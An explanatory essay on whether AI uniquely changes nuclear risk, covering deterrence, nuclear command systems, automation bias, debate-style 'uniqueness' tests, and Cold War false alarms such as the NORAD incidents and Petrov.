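# Theoretical or Near-Term: The Dispute over Whether AI Changes Nuclear Risk in a Unique Way

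## Nuclear deterrence, and what "unique" and "near-term" mean

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain. It depends on weapons that can survive an attack, and on the sensors, computers and communication links that let a government use them. Some of these systems have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts argue that AI is already changing the risk of nuclear war, or soon will, in a way that no earlier technology did. Others reply that the danger is old, or that it is still hypothetical. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people on both sides use the words "unique" and "near-term" in several senses.

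### Why the second strike matters

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. A state that could lose all its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack deters nobody, and in a crisis it gives its rival a reason to strike first. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a first strike a second-strike capability, and an attack on the weapons themselves, before their owner can use them, a counterforce strike. A counterforce strike has to be close to perfect, because an attacker that destroyed 95 percent of a force of 400 warheads would still face 20.

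In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways to help nuclear weapons survive an attack: harden them, hide them, or have many of different kinds. The main types of launcher rely on different mixes of these methods.

A silo is a reinforced underground tube that holds one missile. Silo locations are widely known, so silos rely on their strength and number for protection. An attacker must use at least one accurate warhead on each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on strategic nuclear forces, the United States keeps 450 silos, 400 of them with missiles inside, around bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Silo missiles can launch within minutes of an order. But they cannot move, so if incoming warheads are accurate enough, the only way to save the missiles is to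 launch them before the warheads arrive.

Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile, and they rely on movement rather than armour for protection. An attacker has to find the truck, send its position to a weapon and hit that position before the crew drives away. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, though Lieber and Press think better sensors have since made hiding harder.

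Missile submarines depend almost entirely on concealment, and American governments have long regarded them as the most survivable part of the force. The United States has 14, of which two are in overhaul. The other 12 carry about 1,000 warheads, so a single surviving submarine would have roughly 80. Hidden submarines are hard to reach with orders, so the Navy flies special relay aircraft. Bombers complete the American "triad" of land, sea and air forces. A government can move them visibly as a signal and, unlike a missile, call them back.

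When rivals trust their own second-strike capability, the result is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that stable rivals may still fight, but only if one of them decides that it must. A government's belief that a rival could destroy its missiles can undermine stability even if the belief is wrong, because the government may plan to use the missiles earlier or give field commanders advance authority to launch them. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable that includes Horowitz's essay lists both among the likely reactions to new threats against nuclear forces.

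### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a government receives warning, decides and sends orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to them: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and keeping those forces trained and ready. Under the "always/never" rule, weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, because every extra lock that prevents an unauthorised launch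 can also block an authorised one.

If a missile were launched at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and ground radars would then track it through the middle of its flight. The United States looks for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, because whatever fools a heat detector is unlikely to fool a radar as well. If the warning holds up, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. The President may ask military advisers for their view but has sole authority to decide, and the advisers must then carry out the order. It goes out as a coded message to silos, submarines and bombers.

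A land-based missile can reach another continent in under 30 minutes. The launch sequence for a response takes at least five minutes, according to an article in the online defence journal *War on the Rocks*. That leaves about 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, call the President and decide what to do.

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation on sensor evidence of an attack, before an incoming weapon has landed. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The idea appeals mainly to states with missiles in silos, because an attack could destroy those missiles before launch. Harold Brown, later Secretary of Defense, argued in 1970 that launch on warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive for Moscow. The objection,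 which is just as old, is that nobody can recall a missile and warnings can be false, as both superpowers learned during the Cold War. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, swore that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

McNamara's successors kept the option of launching on warning. A Reagan-era directive stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture. China appears to be moving toward one. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Beijing was making progress on "early warning counterstrike". A Chinese government paper mentions only better early warning and rapid response, and the Arms Control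 Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this does not confirm such a posture.

### Four questions inside "unique"

To call an effect unique is to claim that it would not occur, or not to the same degree, without the cause under discussion. Judging that claim requires a baseline of what would happen anyway. Competitive debaters have a formal test for this, but most writing on AI and nuclear weapons leaves the baseline unstated, so the question "is AI's effect unique?" can mean at least four things.

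One question is whether the effect would occur without AI. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes the large radars and infrared satellites that China has built to detect incoming missiles in time to fire back. A false alarm in such a system could be disastrous with or without AI, so anyone who blames AI for the danger has to show what AI adds to it. AI could add risk if, for instance, software merged the radar and satellite data into one verdict and people could no longer check one against the other. It could also reduce risk by distinguishing real launches from false alarms.

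AI can also be compared with older automation. Computers have handled missile warnings since the early Cold War, so the risk of machine error is not new. When a warning program that follows written rules raises a false alarm, an engineer can look for the rule that misfired. If the program instead learned to recognise launches from examples, there may be no such rule to find. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that machine learning runs on computers that differ little in principle from those in use since the Second World War, but that people generally cannot understand the inner workings of its advanced forms.

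AI can also be compared with other new weapons. A hypersonic glide missile, which manoeuvres at great speed, cuts the time for a decision. A cyberattack can sever the link between a president and a submarine, or corrupt what passes along it. If AI only speeds things up or breaks connections, it belongs in the same category as these. Horowitz argues that it does more, because it combines speed with the temptation to hand one's judgment to an algorithm. If an officer has four minutes and a radar track, an AI aid can put an answer on the screen before the officer has worked out what the track means. This temptation is called automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice from the machine, or to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it.

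AI can also help carry out a cyberattack, which complicates the comparison. In that case, the useful contrast is between the same attack with and without AI.

The last question is whether nuclear stakes turn an ordinary AI failure into a different kind of problem. Horowitz gives the example of a calculator that splits a restaurant bill, where too much trust costs a few dollars. Putting too much trust in an algorithm that watches for missile launches, and that has learned from too little data, is the same type of mistake, but the consequences could be far worse. A faulty radar in the same place arguably carries the same stakes. But developers usually find the flaws in a learning system by watching it work on real cases, and there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so the designers of such an algorithm would have to train it on simulated ones.

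These questions can have different answers. A warning system that learns from examples might be very different from the old software and still add little to a risk that launch on warning already creates. Two analysts who agree about the system itself could then disagree about whether its effect is "unique".

### What counts as AI

Whether AI changes nuclear risk in a unique way can depend on how AI is defined. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined the field in 1955 as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, but "intelligent" has never had a fixed meaning.

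If AI means all software that recognises patterns, including programs that follow hand-written rules, it has been part of nuclear systems for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025) use this broad definition in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, where they count as AI the rule-based programs that identify a missile launch and report it to human operators. A sceptic who adopts their definition can correctly say that AI has long been in the warning system without causing a nuclear war, but that record is little evidence about the safety of a neural network.

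At the other extreme, people reserve the word "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do. Chess and Go once seemed to require intelligence, but when programs mastered them, many observers decided that this was only computation. This habit is called the "AI effect". By this definition, AI is always in the future, because any system that a military installs counts as ordinary software, so no evidence could show that AI has changed nuclear risk.

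Most of the current worry concerns systems that learn from data, especially deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) says that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty already have some AI techniques in their command systems, but that today's deep-learning models would bring a different and larger set of challenges. Official language can blur this distinction. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 promised new technology for "information display and data analysis" and never mentioned AI. By 2025, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, was telling Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Mishra and Reiner read this as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. They are probably right, but some of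 the change may be in vocabulary. "Data analysis" could already have included machine learning, so it is safer to ask about a specific system and its task than about "AI".

### When a risk is "near-term"

A trajectory claim is a prediction of how fast and in what direction a technology will develop. The date it gives for a capability can be far from the date when that capability affects nuclear forces.

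Mishra and Reiner expected in September 2025 that AI systems would reason better and act with more autonomy within four to five years. American NC3 changes more slowly. Its last major upgrade was in the 1980s, and Cortino and Murphy expect the next airborne command post to arrive in the mid to late 2030s. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that many components began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital. It could therefore take a decade for NC3 to have hardware that can run a model that exists today.

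It could also arrive much sooner, because new software does not always require a new aircraft. NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. A capability can affect nuclear risk even before anyone installs it in a nuclear system. If a government expects a rival's AI to be able to find its submarines within five years, it may put its land missiles on higher alert now.

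It therefore helps to grade the evidence separately from the date. *Deployed* means in use in nuclear forces, including their warning systems, as rule-based launch detectors are. *Demonstrated* means shown in a test or simulation. Researchers with ties to the Chinese military have published methods that use AI to recognise ballistic missiles from several sensors at once, but publication does not show that any Chinese command centre uses them. *Forecast* means predicted, as with Mishra and Reiner's expectations for the next five years.

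Each grade applies to a specific claim, and there can be several claims about one technology. For example, one claim is that NORAD has deployed Pathfinder. Another would be that its operators trust the combined picture too much, and deployment alone is not evidence of that. Secrecy also makes claims harder to grade. Richter and Tom think it likely that China does not require two independent sensors to agree before a launch, but they don't have high confidence in this because so little about the system is public. Some capabilities that outsiders consider forecasts may already be in service.

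## How competitive debaters test uniqueness

In policy debate, two teams argue about a change in government policy. American high schools and universities each debate one resolution for a whole season. The affirmative team proposes a plan that fits the resolution, and the negative team attacks it, often by arguing that the plan would lead to a disaster. To win with that argument, the negative has to show that the disaster would not happen without the plan, a requirement debaters call uniqueness.

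Debaters argue from "cards", which are passages from published sources. Each card has a one-sentence summary at the top, called a tag. The debater writes the tag and can overstate what the passage supports.

### The parts of a disadvantage

A disadvantage is an argument that the plan would cause some harm. *CX Topic Analysis Part II The Negative* (Edwards, 2022), a slide deck by a former college debate coach, divides it into three parts. Uniqueness is evidence that the harm is not happening in the present system. The link explains why the plan would cause the harm, and the impact is the harm itself. Many disadvantages also need an internal link, which connects the link to the impact. *1NC — Disadvantages*, a guide from DebateUS!, a company that sells debate materials, gives an example in which a plan to develop the Arctic crowds out China (link), China attacks Taiwan to recover its prestige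 (internal link), and the war goes nuclear (impact).

The affirmative can attack any of these steps. "Non-unique" means the harm is coming or already here, with or without the plan. A link turn is the claim that the plan makes the harm less likely. Impact defence is the claim that the harm would be smaller than the negative says or stop short of catastrophe. A timeframe argument is about when the harm would arrive and whether something else would happen first.

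An affirmative can also use an impact turn, arguing that the supposed harm is good. Kansas State University's *Affirmative Answers to the ________________ Disadvantage*, a checklist with a blank for the name of the disadvantage, warns students in capital letters never to combine a link turn with an impact turn. If a team argues that its plan slows an arms race and also that arms races keep the peace, it has given a reason to reject its own plan.

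### An example about AI in nuclear command

Suppose the plan is for the United States to rely more on AI in its nuclear command systems. Experts debated that motion at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The disadvantage below is an illustration, but all its evidence is published.

For uniqueness, the negative could cite CSIS's event announcement, *PONI Live Debate*, to argue that people are in control now. It notes that the government promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in any decision to launch. But the promise covers only the launch decision, not how much software may shape the advice that comes before it.

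For the link, the negative cites the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign-policy organisation, which warns that AI in nuclear command brings automation bias, shorter decision times and opaque reasoning. The negative argues from this that the plan would make a president more likely to act on a machine's mistake. The passage is about an arms race with China, so using it as evidence for an accidental launch goes beyond what it says.

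The internal link could come from the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, which notes that a leader may have only minutes to decide under launch on warning. The negative uses this to argue that nobody would catch the mistake in time.

The impact card is meant to prove how bad the result would be. It quotes the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), which calls the catastrophic risks of nuclear use "certain and comparatively well-understood". FAS is contrasting these risks with the risks of AI, which it calls uncertain, though a careless tag could make the quote look like a prediction of war. The affirmative could quote the part about AI to weaken the link.

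The affirmative might begin its reply with "non-unique". DebateUS!'s *How to Answer a Politics Disadvantage* teaches students to attack uniqueness at every step. The affirmative could argue that AI is already entering nuclear systems, that presidents already have only minutes to decide, or that the risk of nuclear war is already high. For the first claim, it could cite ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which introduces a conversation about where AI "is starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning, but that phrase comes from a list of discussion topics and names no system. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* is stronger evidence because it finds that five nuclear-weapon states already have some AI in their command systems. The negative would answer that the same study treats deep learning as a bigger challenge, so the older AI is not the right baseline.

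The affirmative could make a link turn by quoting General Anthony Cotton, who said as head of US Strategic Command that AI makes nuclear command more resilient and strengthens deterrence. The card would show what a well-placed commander believes, but it would include no test of his claim.

For impact defence, debaters can cite Breaking Defense (2025), which reported that nobody on either side of the expert debate wanted AI to decide on a launch. This evidence rebuts a scenario in which AI launches the missiles, but not this disadvantage, in which a human makes the decision based on bad advice.

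The Arms Control Association article adds that leaders would have days or weeks in some scenarios. The two teams could therefore quote neighbouring sentences from the same paragraph, and they would mainly be arguing about whether launch on warning is the scenario that matters.

### How much the plan adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange is 10% without the plan and 30% with it. The plan adds 20 percentage points of risk. If the chance is instead 90% without the plan and 92% with it, the plan adds only 2 points. The world is far more dangerous in the second case, but nearly all of that danger would exist without the plan.

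The usual reply to "non-unique" is that small additions to a grave risk still count. If a nuclear exchange would kill 100 million people, raising its probability by 2 percentage points adds 2 million expected deaths, and few plans do enough good to make up for that. So "non-unique" often shrinks a disadvantage without eliminating it. How much it shrinks depends on how the harm builds up. In a linear disadvantage, each additional cause adds some risk, regardless of the others. In a threshold disadvantage, the harm occurs once events pass a certain point, so a plan adds nothing if they already have. AI in nuclear command looks mostly linear, since each new tool could add its own errors. But there could also be thresholds, for instance if a rival responded to a particular system by adopting launch on warning.

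The reply is flawed because it works for almost any number above zero. An increase of a thousandth of a percentage point would still mean 1,000 expected deaths. And if Cotton is right about resilience, the plan might lower the risk by 3 points instead of raising it by 2. Multiplying the change in risk by 100 million deaths does not help when the evidence cannot show whether the risk goes up or down.

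A high baseline can also help a plan meant to reduce the danger. Under this argument, which debaters call "try or die," a plan with a modest chance of preventing a likely disaster is worth trying. DebateUS!'s *NATO Topic Argument Outline with Explanation* (2022), a guide to one season's arguments, says that affirmative teams will often win this way if they prove that Russia is already a threat.

### How one forecast serves both sides

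The trajectory claim is that AI will enter nuclear systems regardless of what the plan does. If the negative blames the plan for bringing AI in, this claim removes most of the blame. It also supports a plan that prepares for AI. A teaching guide on the University of Vermont's website explains that conceding "not unique" strengthens a link turn, because a harm that is coming anyway is a reason to adopt a plan that reduces it. The guide describes failing to see this as the most common error. In 2022, for example, a University of North Texas debate camp wrote a case that treated the development of AI as inevitable and argued that NATO should write rules to prevent the worst uses.

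The same claim weakens the case for a plan to ban AI, because a ban will probably fail if nobody can stop AI. Edwards offers negative teams a passage from the law professor Edward Rubin, who argued that any single country that banned progress in automation would fall behind economically and soon give up.

An affirmative team that wants to prepare for AI must argue that AI's adoption is inevitable but its safety is still undecided, because preparation achieves nothing if accidents are inevitable too.

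The opposite claim, that AI is decades away from nuclear command, weakens the impact because other dangers would come first and engineers would have time to fix the faults. But it may preserve uniqueness. If no AI would otherwise enter the system for decades, a plan that puts it there sooner is clearly the cause. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 without the plan and in 2035 with it (again, invented numbers), the plan would cause 15 extra years of exposure. The same claim hurts the case for a plan that prepares for AI, because, according to the Vermont guide, a team gets no credit for solving a problem that is not going to happen.

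"Decades away" has become harder to defend as a claim about AI in general. By August 2026, DebateUS! was selling evidence under the headings "AGI soon (2026)" and "ASI (2027-8)". AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and ASI means AI that far exceeds them. But these forecasts are about when a capability will exist, and nuclear command may adopt it years later.

### AI and nuclear weapons as debate topics

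School debaters have encountered both subjects in recent years, though not always as the official topic. In the National Federation of State High School Associations' vote for the 2022–23 topic, state associations and national debate organisations chose emerging technologies over climate change by 30–13. According to the federation's *Emerging Technologies Selected as 2022-2023 National Policy Debate Topic*, the resolution was that the federal government should "substantially increase its security cooperation" with NATO in artificial intelligence, biotechnology or cybersecurity.

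Nuclear war came up in that season's arguments. Edwards (2022), in *CX Topic Analysis Part I The Affirmative*, suggested a plan to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, and listed "escalation to nuclear war" among the harms it would prevent. A University of Michigan camp case for human control of AI weapons included the claim that machines could escalate a crisis faster than anyone could stop it. Negative teams could answer Edwards's ban with his "Breakout" disadvantage, the argument that giving up such weapons signals weakness and leads to war. They could answer a plan to build the weapons with his "Arms Race" disadvantage, the argument that new weapons lead to war by accident or miscalculation.

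Nuclear weapons have done less well as a standalone topic. Ellis (2025), in *Limiting the Role of the United States Nuclear Weapons Arsenal*, noted that high schools had not debated a nuclear weapons topic in 20 years, although college debaters did in 2023–24. A proposal on nuclear weapons reduction lost 25–17 to intellectual property for the 2024–25 season, according to OnFocus' *NFHS Announces “Intellectual Property Rights” to be 2024-25 National High School Policy*. NFHS (2026) announced that "Nuclear Weapons" had lost 23–8 to health insurance for 2026–27. The losing resolution would have had the government "substantially reduce the size and/or restrict the roles of its nuclear weapons arsenal". The National Speech and Debate Association's *Synopsis of Problem Areas and Resolutions for 2026-2027*, which presented the official case for the resolution, described students as "enamored" of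 nuclear policy.

The ballot for the 2027–28 debate topic includes both nuclear arms control and AI governance. One resolution in NFHS's *Five Resolutions Advance to Final Ballot for 2027-28 National Policy Debate Topic* (2026) is that the federal government should "negotiate and implement binding international nuclear arms control". Another is that it should "substantially increase its negotiations toward an agreement" with China on one or more of AI governance, climate change, global health security and outer space. NFHS will announce the winner in early January 2027.

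Debates on the China resolution could involve both AI and nuclear weapons. *U.S.–PRC Relations as the 2027–2028 NFHS Policy Debate Topic* (Beier, 2026), which proposed the resolution, includes a sample plan to extend an existing US–China commitment on nuclear AI to autonomous weapons, targeting and command systems. Beier left out trade because the two governments were already negotiating about it, which would create "fatal uniqueness problems". *Inside the 2027-2028 NFHS Policy Topic Writing Process*, by the National Debate Coaches Association, records similar worries about other regions at the topic meeting.

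### Whether the method finds the truth

The method's main strength is that it forces people to state a baseline, which experts often don't do. FAS, for example, writes that many AI risks "create new or exacerbate old issues", and cites a nuclear launch decision as one case. A debater would have to choose between "create" and "exacerbate", because a new problem calls for a different argument from an old one that AI makes slightly worse.

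But debaters who state a baseline can still disagree about what it is. In August 2026, DebateUS! advertised "Uniqueness arguments both ways on the China-US AI leadership race" to subscribers. A student subscription cost $100 a year. A negative team that says a plan would end America's lead needs evidence that America is ahead, while an affirmative team that promises to restore the lead needs evidence that it is slipping. Selling both is legitimate, since students must argue both sides and learn the best evidence against their own position. But a team picks its baseline to suit its argument, whereas anyone trying to estimate a risk should establish the baseline first.

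The method also rewards extreme impacts. If judges multiply probability by harm, a small chance of nuclear war outweighs nearly everything else, so teams have a reason to end every chain of consequences in nuclear war. The Atlanta Urban Debate League's *Pandemic AFF (MS Novice)*, a beginners' file from the NATO season, covers a plan to deal with pandemics. In the disadvantage it explains to students, debaters argue that NATO should spend its money on deterring Russia instead, and the chain ends in "World War 3".

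Selective quotation is a related problem. *Russia Aggression DA*, a file for the NATO season that includes a section on autonomous weapons, argues that more NATO cooperation would lead to nuclear war. Its impact card is tagged "Escalation in Ukraine leads to nuclear war between NATO and Russia", but the historian Alexander Hill, whose article appears under the tag, called a launch "a remote possibility" and thought that nuclear use probably wasn't imminent. Hill did expect the danger to rise dramatically if Ukraine, with Western support, threatened territory that Putin considers Russian, but the tag omits that condition. The uniqueness card is supposed to show that the harm is not yet under way, but it quotes Putin already threatening to respond to NATO. The DebateUS! guide calls this type of argument "incredibly non-unique", since Russia had already invaded Ukraine.

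Coaches can be harsh about such evidence. The same guide mocks one camp case for claiming that China would adopt NATO's norms on AI, and says the evidence contains "nothing of the sort". It expects good negative teams to expose weak cards. Teams can often do this because files usually print much more of an article than the debater reads aloud. The Russia file, for example, includes Hill's doubts in full, so an opponent could read them to the judge.

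That safeguard depends on the opponent noticing, and common sense may not be enough. In a 2003 article on the University of Vermont's website, the debate coach David Cheshier described how the national circuit treated claims that a mental health bill would affect the war in Iraq or a tax cut. Most people thought the connection was very weak, but an affirmative team could not win the point by saying so without high-quality evidence. Such evidence can be hard to find, because scholars seldom publish rebuttals to chains of events that only debaters have proposed.

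The best defence of the method is that it exists to teach. In *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI*, a coach's appeal for support, Bauschard (2026) promises that students will gain critical thinking and a working knowledge of AI. A student can gain both even from a round in which the chain of events is absurd. The judge's decision in that round shows which team argued better from its cards, but it is poor evidence of how likely a nuclear war is.

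## Cold War warning computers and the claim that the danger is old

A sceptic can also use history to defend the "non-unique" answer, arguing that AI adds little to an old hazard because machines have given nuclear forces false warnings for decades without causing a war. False warnings of missile attack go back at least to 1960, when a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what errors the old machines made and how people noticed them, because AI could change either.

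### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live display.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was fake, so they began the procedures for a real one. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their officers had noticed that this data did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The radars were working normally and had detected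 none. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning false in under six minutes.

By then ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none of them did, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had an interest in reassuring Carter.

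Nobody fully explained how the test data got into the live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander was still unsure four months later whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

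The next serious alarm came seven months later. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed it for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD's staff said by phone that they had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller at Strategic Air Command still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. The display then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

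The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, and all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The officer then called a second, higher-level conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference automatically sets off precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The alert lasted about half an hour.

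The cause was a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what their system was sending. The false warnings came back on 6 June, while they were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again.

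Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the officers doubted the June warnings: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third clues were lucky, because another fault might have produced consistent numbers that resembled an attack. The 1979 test data did, because someone had designed it that way. In both years, officers had a more dependable protection, which was that they could compare NORAD's display with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

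People still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But in 1985, witnesses from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had happened at the same time. Hart and Goldwater are probably right about the nights they studied, since nobody convened the highest-level conference, which includes the President. But their conclusion doesn't address Sagan's argument about the same faults occurring in worse circumstances.

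The most famous story from this period is poor evidence. It comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who was repeating what Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski was reportedly one minute from calling the President when his military assistant phoned to say that the attack was not real. The National Security Archive placed the assistant's call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

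### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Its new early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe the political tension at the time, as the United States prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he told them the system had malfunctioned.

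Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises the reasons Petrov later gave for judging the alarm false. Mainly, he expected an American first strike to use a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov spent most of his time fine-tuning the software for Oko, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He therefore knew the system's weaknesses better than most officers would have. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) gives the usual explanation of the fault, that a satellite mistook sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a missile launch.

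Some of Petrov's reasons were weaker than others. The radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of radar confirmation was at first weak evidence of a false alarm. His argument from the small number of missiles depended on his training. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) notes that it had prepared him for an all-out attack. If the United States had fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis describes Petrov's judgment as a gut feeling and thinks the protocols required him to report the attack.

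It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. The popular story assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. But the Soviet Union had arguably built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. If so, a different report from Petrov might have led to a dangerous alert but not a launch.

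### RYaN and Perimeter

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a programme called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Officers abroad collected possible signs of these preparations, and a computer model estimated Soviet strength relative to the United States.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the Soviet computer model in a 1990 review that the American government declassified in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

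This was a different kind of failure from a bad chip or a reflection off a cloud. The computer could mislead even when it worked perfectly, because its score depended on which factors the designers had chosen and how they weighted them. Nor could radar be used to disprove the score, which did not indicate whether missiles were in flight. That makes RYaN a closer precedent than Oko for an AI system that advises leaders on a rival's intentions. But it is unclear how much the score influenced anyone. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, while documents declassified since then suggest that some of them did.

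Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Experts disagree about how automatic it was. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes a system that would apparently launch the whole remaining arsenal once its sensors had confirmed nuclear strikes and it had lost contact with the General Staff. The National Security Archive describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to fire special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

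Experts also disagree about Perimeter's history. Ford believes that the Soviet Union deployed it and that Russia still has it in service. The National Security Archive says only that it may have been operational into the early 1990s, and Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it may never have been fully deployed. In every version, Perimeter shows that automation close to the launch decision is an old idea. But only Ford's version is a precedent for a machine that can launch without a person, because the others still require someone to act.

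### Why almost every alarm is false

When attacks are very rare, even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system raises one false alarm a year, that a real attack happens once in 10,000 years on average, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks. Over 10,000 years it would raise 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 genuine ones. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is therefore

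0.99 ÷ (10,000 + 0.99) ≈ 0.01%.

If better sensors or software cut false alarms to one a century, there would be only 100 in the same period, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise a hundredfold, but only to about 1%. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change either result.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack is at the time. In a severe crisis, attacks might be as likely as if they happened once in ten years:

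| False alarms | Rate of real attacks | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | Once in 10,000 years | 0.01% |
| One a century | Once in 10,000 years | 1% |
| One a year | Once in 10 years (crisis) | 9% |
| One a century | Once in 10 years (crisis) | 91% |

An officer who dismisses every alarm would almost always be right in peacetime. In a crisis, dismissing an alarm could be a serious mistake, but so could trusting it, because about one in ten alarms would be false even with the better system. The calculation assumes that the risk of a false alarm stays the same in a crisis, but it might rise if forces on both sides were moving and testing their equipment.

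The real system produced far more than one warning a year. By Hart and Goldwater's count, American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to the end of June 1980, as well as 3,703 routine ones. The officers raised only four to the next level, because of a rocket body falling out of orbit, the 1979 test data, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip.

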